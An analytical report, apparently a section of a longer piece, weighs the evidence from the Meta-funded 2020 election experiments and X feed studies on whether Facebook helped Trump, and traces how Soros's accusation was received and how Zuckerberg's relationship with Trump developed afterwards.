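The strongest evidence about votes comes from a collaboration between academics and Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, which paid for the research. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Several of the academics had other financial ties to the company.

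*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. From September 24 to November 3, 2020, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw other ads in place of political ones. Another group on Facebook lost only list-targeted ads, which campaigns use their own data to aim at people such as supporters on an uploaded list, visitors to their website, or users who resemble either group.

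The average Facebook user in the comparison group, where the researchers changed nothing, saw 23 political ads a week. Most presidential ads went to people who already supported the candidate. Independents saw the fewest, and undecided voters saw fewer than people who had made up their minds. Two-thirds of the partisan presidential ads were Democratic. About 46 percent of presidential ads asked for donations, and only 26 percent tried to persuade. List-targeted ads made up between 73 and 90 percent of presidential ads, depending on how the researchers defined one, so Facebook's refusal to limit targeting mattered to both campaigns.

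Removing the ads had no detectable effect on how favorably people viewed Trump, whether they voted, or whom they voted for. It also had no detectable effect on political knowledge, including the ability to tell true statements from circulating misinformation. This counts against the fear that the candidate-ad exemption was misleading large numbers of voters, at least in those weeks.

The researchers could not rule out an effect on votes large enough to decide a close state. They scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1, and anything else as 0. For the Facebook users who lost all their political ads, they could rule out only changes in the average score of more than 0.027. A change of 0.027 would shift the margin by 27 votes per thousand people.

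They also estimated that the ads added 0.020 net votes per person for the user's own party, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.042. This figure combines Democratic ads helping Biden with Republican ads helping Trump, so it does not measure an advantage for either candidate.

One result ran against Soros's claim. When only list-targeted ads were removed, people voted for Trump slightly more, by 0.027, which would suggest those ads had been hurting him. But the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and removing all political ads had no such effect. Allcott and colleagues think the result was probably due to chance.

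The experiment resembles the halt on political ads that Soros demanded in February 2020, but it covers only the last six weeks of the campaign, when most voters had already decided. Ads may have more effect earlier in a campaign, and money they raised in the spring could have paid for canvassing or television in the fall. Even for those six weeks, the researchers could not rule out that the ads were cost-effective for the campaigns. The upper limit of their estimate was 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, compared with about six for television ads in an earlier study.

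### Leaving Facebook altogether

A companion experiment, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), is the most direct test of whether Facebook helped Trump, because it removed the feed, ads, groups and everything else at once. The researchers recruited 19,857 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay off for one week, so that everyone would experience quitting. Most people complied, and daily use in the first group fell by about 83 percent compared with the others.

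Leaving Facebook lowered the Trump vote score by an average of 0.026 per participant, using the same scoring of 1, 0 and −1. Among 1,000 participants, that equals 13 Trump voters switching to Biden, each lowering the total by 2, or 26 Trump voters staying home, each lowering it by 1. Allcott and colleagues describe these as 1.3 and 2.6 percent of Trump voters. But the average covers everyone in the sample, so they are percentages of all participants, and the share of Trump voters who changed would be higher.

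The P value was 0.015, which means that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5 percent of the time if Facebook had no effect. But the researchers were testing many outcomes, and some were bound to look impressive by chance. They had therefore committed in advance to counting a result only if its Q value, which corrects for the number of tests, was below 0.05. Q for this result was 0.076, above that threshold.

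The estimate is still worth taking seriously because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.046 to −0.005, and it stayed below zero even under worst-case assumptions about people who dropped out. People who left Facebook also seemed less likely to believe some false stories that hurt Biden, such as the claim that his son's laptop proved he had taken bribes, though the overall improvement in spotting misinformation was not statistically significant.

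However, leaving Facebook barely changed how people felt about Trump. Based on the small drop in his favorability, the researchers would have expected the vote score to fall by about 0.008, less than a third of the drop they found. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on votes.

If the estimate is right, Facebook raised Trump's share of the two-party vote among these users by 1.16 percentage points. Biden carried Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so an effect of that size could matter. However, the participants were regular users willing to quit for $150, and the researchers warn against applying the figure to the whole electorate. The experiment also did not show what would happen if Facebook disappeared for everyone, which would change what other media covered as well.

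### The chronological feed and the emergency changes

Neither experiment isolates the ranking system that Soros blamed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested it in the same collaboration by giving some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platform. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, as Soros would have predicted, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Over three months, the new feed did not significantly change their polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* noted that they were also no more or less likely to vote.

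Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Facebook had changed the normal feed while the experiment was running. They counted 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, which Facebook designed to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021. Guess and colleagues had run their experiment from September 24 to December 23, so they may have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

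Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used". That caveat addresses only part of the objection, because Bagchi and colleagues criticized an unreported change to the comparison group midway through the experiment. *Science*, which had published the study, printed the criticism with an editorial. The journal's editor in chief, Holden Thorp, wanted future readers of the paper to know of the concerns, according to a press report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta’s Claims It Isn’t Polarizing*.

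The objection seems fair, but it matters less for Trump's vote than for what people believed after the election. The drop in untrustworthy news began on election day, when the ad-removal and deactivation experiments were ending. The timing of most of the 63 changes isn't public, so Facebook may have made some of them earlier. Earlier changes would hardly have affected the ad experiment, since both groups kept the same ranked feed. But they could have affected the deactivation experiment, because the people who stayed on Facebook would have seen less untrustworthy news than usual. In that case, the experiment might understate what the ordinary feed did for Trump.

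### Newer experiments on X

Research on X, formerly Twitter, suggests another reason for caution about the chronological-feed result. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, but their party allegiance did not change.

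Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If Facebook worked the same way, an experiment that turned ranking off for three months in 2020 would not capture any effect ranking had in earlier years. That is far from certain, because X under Elon Musk was a different platform from Facebook in 2020, and only a minority of X's users had chosen its chronological feed.

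*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, feelings toward the other party had shifted by about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer" scale. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Science Media Centre Spain that this was roughly equal to three years of natural change. So ranking can affect political feelings, though disliking the other party more does not necessarily change anyone's vote.

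### How the results fit together

The results of the Facebook experiments can all be correct. Ads were a small part of what people saw, and a chronological feed still contains posts from the same friends, groups and pages. If Trump benefited mainly from the free posts that circulated on Facebook, removing ads would have little effect on his vote and reordering the feed might not have much either, but people leaving Facebook would reduce it. The results are also statistically compatible, because the ad experiment could not rule out an effect about as large as the one in the deactivation experiment. It is also possible that the deactivation result was due to chance and Facebook had no effect on Trump's vote.

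Even if Facebook did help Trump, that would not show that the two were exchanging favors. Allcott and colleagues suggest that Trump's campaign may have used Facebook better than Biden's did, or that the posts people saw there favored Trump on balance. Both could be true without anyone at the company wanting him to win. A ranking rule that Facebook changed for Trump's benefit, or a discount that only his campaign received, would be better evidence of an arrangement. The ad audits found price gaps in both directions and no such discount, but Facebook disclosed too little about targeting and pricing for outsiders to rule one out.

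## How was the accusation received, then and since?

Most news outlets treated Soros's accusation as unproven, and conservative ones called it a conspiracy theory. Zuckerberg ignored Soros's demands and still runs the company. After losing in 2020, Trump accused Zuckerberg of working against him. The two men have since become openly friendly, and Meta has gained from it.

### The first reports

Bloomberg's first report from Davos noted that Soros had offered no evidence, and other outlets repeated the point. The Washington Times (2020) credited that observation to Bloomberg, called Soros a "Democratic megadonor" and said he was alleging a conspiracy. But the same article quoted Bosworth's leaked post about Facebook's responsibility for Trump's 2016 victory. The Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick also mentioned critics who thought the platform's nature helped Trump, whether or not there was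 a deal.

It was unfair to say Soros had offered no evidence after he published his reasons in the New York Times, but reporters still did little to test them. Fox Business led with Facebook's denial, and by mid-February the coverage was mostly about his demands. Headlines also left out the qualifications in his letter. The technology site The Next Web described Zuckerberg as "on Trump's side", and a hostile report in The Western Journal, *George Soros Pushes Wild Conspiracy Theory About a Deal*, called his "arrangement" a deal.

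### Similar charges from Warren and Clinton

In October 2019 Elizabeth Warren, a senator then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, bought a Facebook ad saying that Zuckerberg had endorsed Trump. Later in the ad, she admitted that this was false. Snopes' *Did Elizabeth Warren’s Campaign Say Mark Zuckerberg Had Endorsed Trump?* (2019) reproduced the text, in which Warren wrote that Zuckerberg had given Trump "free rein to lie on his platform" and that "Facebook just cashes Trump's checks". She wanted to see whether Facebook would approve a false ad, and it quickly did. The ad linked to a petition for her plan to break up the biggest technology companies.

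Warren accused Facebook of profiting from Trump's lies. *No, Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse Donald Trump* (Holan, 2019) reports that she put his campaign's spending at $1 million a week. She also said Facebook had already helped elect him once, but she did not allege that he was giving the company anything except advertising money.

Goodman and Kornbluh (2019), in *How Facebook shot themselves in the foot in their Elizabeth Warren spat*, summarized Warren's argument as saying that choosing to profit from lies amounts to endorsing a particular kind of candidate. That stretches the word "endorse", since the exemption was open to Warren too. They also noted that Facebook had compared itself to a broadcaster in its defense, and they took this as an accidental request for regulation.

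Hillary Clinton's charge was closer to Soros's. She told Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic that Facebook was "not just going to reelect Trump, but intend[s] to reelect Trump". Joe.My.God.'s *Hillary Clinton* reproduces the passage, and Washington Examiner's *Hillary Clinton* (2020), a critical commentary, quotes the interview at greater length. Clinton said she believed somebody or something had persuaded Zuckerberg that it was to his and Facebook's advantage "not to cross Trump". She had herself asked Facebook why it had left up a slowed-down video that made Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic House speaker, seem impaired. The company replied that users could make up their own minds.

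Clinton went further than Warren by alleging intent. A company can avoid crossing a president without getting anything back, but Soros said that Trump would protect Facebook in return for its help. Soros was not simply repeating Clinton, since LaFrance posted her remarks on January 25, two days after Soros's dinner in Davos.

### The conservative reply

Conservatives made their fullest case against Soros in Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection*. The center, a think tank that investigates the funding of liberal causes, called the idea that Facebook was promoting Trump "a conspiracy theory" and argued that Soros and Clinton really wanted "more censorship of conservative voices". Its evidence was that Facebook treated conservatives badly:

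- Former curators of Trending Topics said that colleagues had buried conservative stories, although one blamed the curators' own biases and not orders from the company.
- In 2016 the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups, gave Facebook a list of 200 groups to ban. Facebook banned at least 57.
- In 2019 Facebook banned Milo Yiannopoulos and Laura Loomer, two vocal Trump supporters, as "dangerous" individuals.
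- Most of Facebook's fact-checkers were, in the center's view, liberal.
- More Facebook employees gave money to Clinton in 2016 than to any other candidate, and Sandberg endorsed her.

Other conservatives focused on the critics' motives. Bois wrote in *George Soros Attacks Facebook* that leftists were "trashing" the company because Zuckerberg had decided to allow more free speech. The Western Journal noted that Soros had given over $20 million to Democratic candidates and liberal groups in the 2018 election cycle. The Washington Examiner mocked Clinton for saying Zuckerberg had too much power while asking him to use more of it, and added that Democrats had celebrated Facebook's role in Obama's campaigns.

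Given their politics, Facebook's employees as a whole probably did not want Trump to win, but Trump and Zuckerberg could still have had an understanding. The evidence for systematic bias against conservatives is also weaker than the list of incidents suggests. A report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, written after Trump's suspension, found no trustworthy large-scale study showing that platforms removed conservative content for ideological reasons. The report called the bias claim "itself a form of disinformation", but a lack of studies is not enough to justify that description.

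There was some evidence that Facebook favored Trump's supporters. Techdirt's *Yes, Facebook Treats Trump Fans Differently* (2020) argued that Facebook had relaxed its misinformation rules for pro-Trump pages. Two strikes in 90 days normally made an account a "repeat offender", which could reduce its reach and temporarily stop it from advertising. In one case, a Facebook employee escalated the matter internally after fact-checkers labeled posts by the conservative video maker PragerU. Techdirt called the favorable treatment "a kind of affirmative action". This slightly supports Soros's claim, but Facebook may just have been trying to avoid complaints of bias.

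The censorship charge is stronger against Soros's demand that Facebook be held liable for its users' posts than against his demand for a temporary ban on political ads. Liability would have given Facebook good reason to remove more posts, including some that were true. The ad ban would have applied to both parties. Trump's campaign spent just under $20 million on Facebook ads in 2019, according to figures in The Western Journal, and the Democratic candidate Tom Steyer spent $16.8 million.

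### What came of the demands

Soros could not have forced Zuckerberg out. Market Realist's *Soros Has a Big Problem with Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2020) explained that Zuckerberg held most of the voting shares, so other shareholders could not outvote him. He was still chairman and chief executive in April 2026, according to *Oligarchs and the Trump Admin* (2026), a timeline by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of him. Sandberg stepped down as chief operating officer in 2022, but there is no sign that Soros's demand contributed to her departure.

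Facebook did not adopt the long ban on political ads either, though it briefly restricted them around the 2020 election. Five years later Meta banned them in the European Union, but only because it considered the EU's disclosure rules "unworkable", according to Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far*.

Section 230 survived Trump's first term and Biden's presidency, so Soros did not get the publisher liability he wanted. Juries have instead held Meta responsible for its own conduct. According to the Revolving Door Project, a New Mexico jury found in March 2026 that Meta had misled users about safety and failed to protect children from predators, and ordered it to pay $375 million. That same month, a California jury awarded $4.2 million to a woman who had become addicted to Instagram as a child.

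A far larger judgment, for $25 billion, followed in October 2026 in a state's case over Meta's privacy practices. Washington Free Beacon's *Soros AG Behind $25 Billion Judgment Against Meta* (2026) emphasized that Soros had given over $100,000 to support the political rise of the attorney general who brought the case. The campaign donation does not show that Soros had any part in the case, which was not about liability for users' posts.

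### Trump's accusation that Facebook helped Biden

After the 2020 election, Trump and his supporters said that Zuckerberg had helped Biden. Late that year, the Fox News host Laura Ingraham suggested that Zuckerberg might have paid off election officials in Georgia to secure Biden's victory (Ecarma 2026, *How Fox News learned to love Meta*).

They complained mainly about donations to election offices. The Washington Examiner's *Trump raged about ‘plot’ by Zuckerberg to topple him in 2020* reported that Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had given these offices $420 million. In some states the money went disproportionately to Democratic-leaning counties. ABC News' *New Trump book defends 2018 Putin meeting, taunts rivals* attributed this partly to conservative politicians turning the money down, as Trump warned against funding offices that might encourage voting by mail. The imbalance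 is therefore weak evidence that Zuckerberg wanted to favor Biden, though the money could still have helped Democrats.

Republicans also objected to Facebook's moderation. In October 2020 the company slowed the spread of a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter, pending review by fact-checkers.

Trump made his accusation in a 2024 picture book, *Save America*. He wrote that Zuckerberg "told me there was nobody like Trump on Facebook" but "steered it against me", according to Fortune (2024). He also complained that Zuckerberg would bring his wife to dinners and be charming while plotting against him. Soros had treated much the same compliment from Zuckerberg as a sign of an arrangement, and other critics had been suspicious of the White House dinner, but Trump cited the flattery and the dinners as proof of Zuckerberg's duplicity. He threatened that Zuckerberg would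 "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he did anything illegal in the 2024 election.

Meta did not comment on the book. The Revolving Door Project noted that in August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, expressing regret for some moderation decisions and promising to be "neutral". He wrote that Facebook should not have demoted the laptop story, and that he did not plan to repeat the election donations. Casey Newton, the technology journalist who writes Platformer, rejected Trump's charge. He said Zuckerberg had done nothing to steer Facebook against Trump, and that researchers had later found little observable effect on the result. That finding also counts against Soros's claim, although the experiments did not rule out a small benefit to Trump.

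### Trump and Meta after the suspension

Facebook and Instagram kept Trump suspended for two years. In March 2024 he was still calling Facebook the "enemy of the people", and he dropped his support for banning TikTok because a ban would help Meta. Zuckerberg was more conciliatory that July, calling Trump's raised fist after an assassination attempt "one of the most badass things I've ever seen" (Chang and Wagner, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg says Donald Trump’s reaction to being shot was ‘badass’*). But he declined to endorse either candidate and said Meta was recommending less political content, a stance far from the electoral help Soros had described.

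Zuckerberg dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, after the November 2024 election. Before the inauguration, Trump's adviser Stephen Miller told Zuckerberg he could help reform America, but on Trump's terms, according to New York Times reporting quoted in The Atlantic (2025). Zuckerberg indicated he would not obstruct Trump's agenda. In January 2025, Zuckerberg's political aides gave Miller a private preview of Meta's coming policy changes, according to press reporting quoted in The UnPopulist (2025).

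Meta announced those changes on January 7, 2025. It replaced its fact-checking program in the United States with notes written by users, which left the exemption for candidates' ads with little purpose there. It also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. In a television interview quoted by Northeastern University, Joel Kaplan, the Republican who had just replaced Clegg as policy chief, said Trump's "commitment to free expression" had created an opportunity. Zuckerberg said he wanted to promote free expression and reduce moderation errors, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

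Meta also donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. Trump had sued months after leaving office, calling the platforms' actions "illegal, shameful censorship", according to Fortune (2025). The Revolving Door Project said $22 million of the settlement was intended for his presidential library and listed Meta among the donors to his White House ballroom.

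The administration did things Meta wanted. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered federal officials not to press platforms to remove posts. In February 2025 he threatened to retaliate against countries that taxed digital services, and India, New Zealand and Canada dropped such taxes within months. That August he threatened tariffs over the same taxes, days after Zuckerberg raised the issue at the White House, according to a Bloomberg report that Platformer cited. The timing suggests Zuckerberg had some influence, but Trump had made a similar threat six months earlier. Newton noted that many of these measures also helped the other big platforms, and that Trump had not made the FTC drop its antitrust suit.

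Zuckerberg and Trump stayed close in 2026. In January Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser, as president and vice chairman, and in March Trump appointed Zuckerberg to his council of science and technology advisers. In a later call with Trump, Zuckerberg opposed a White House plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, according to Charles (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg Told Trump How He Felt About Possible AI Regulatory Agency*. Trump announced a pact with the AI industry at the end of September, and Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg.

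This relationship looks more like mutual assistance than anything Soros could document in 2020. But it followed a suspension, a lawsuit and a threat of prison, so it is poor evidence of an arrangement in 2019. Zuckerberg may have been buying protection against Trump himself. Neither Newton nor the Revolving Door Project mentioned Soros's accusation in their accounts.

### Soros since 2020

Soros seems to have said little in public about Facebook since his letter to the Financial Times. The latest essay featured on his website was still one that CNN published in June 2023, about whether democracy could survive several crises at once.

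Soros's family office, Soros Fund Management, has since increased its stake in Meta by 596 percent, according to a quarterly filing described in *Soros Fund Management's 596% Bet On Meta Platforms* (Prior, 2026). By November 2026 it had a paper loss on the investment. In 2018, Sandberg had wanted to know whether Soros was betting that the stock would fall.
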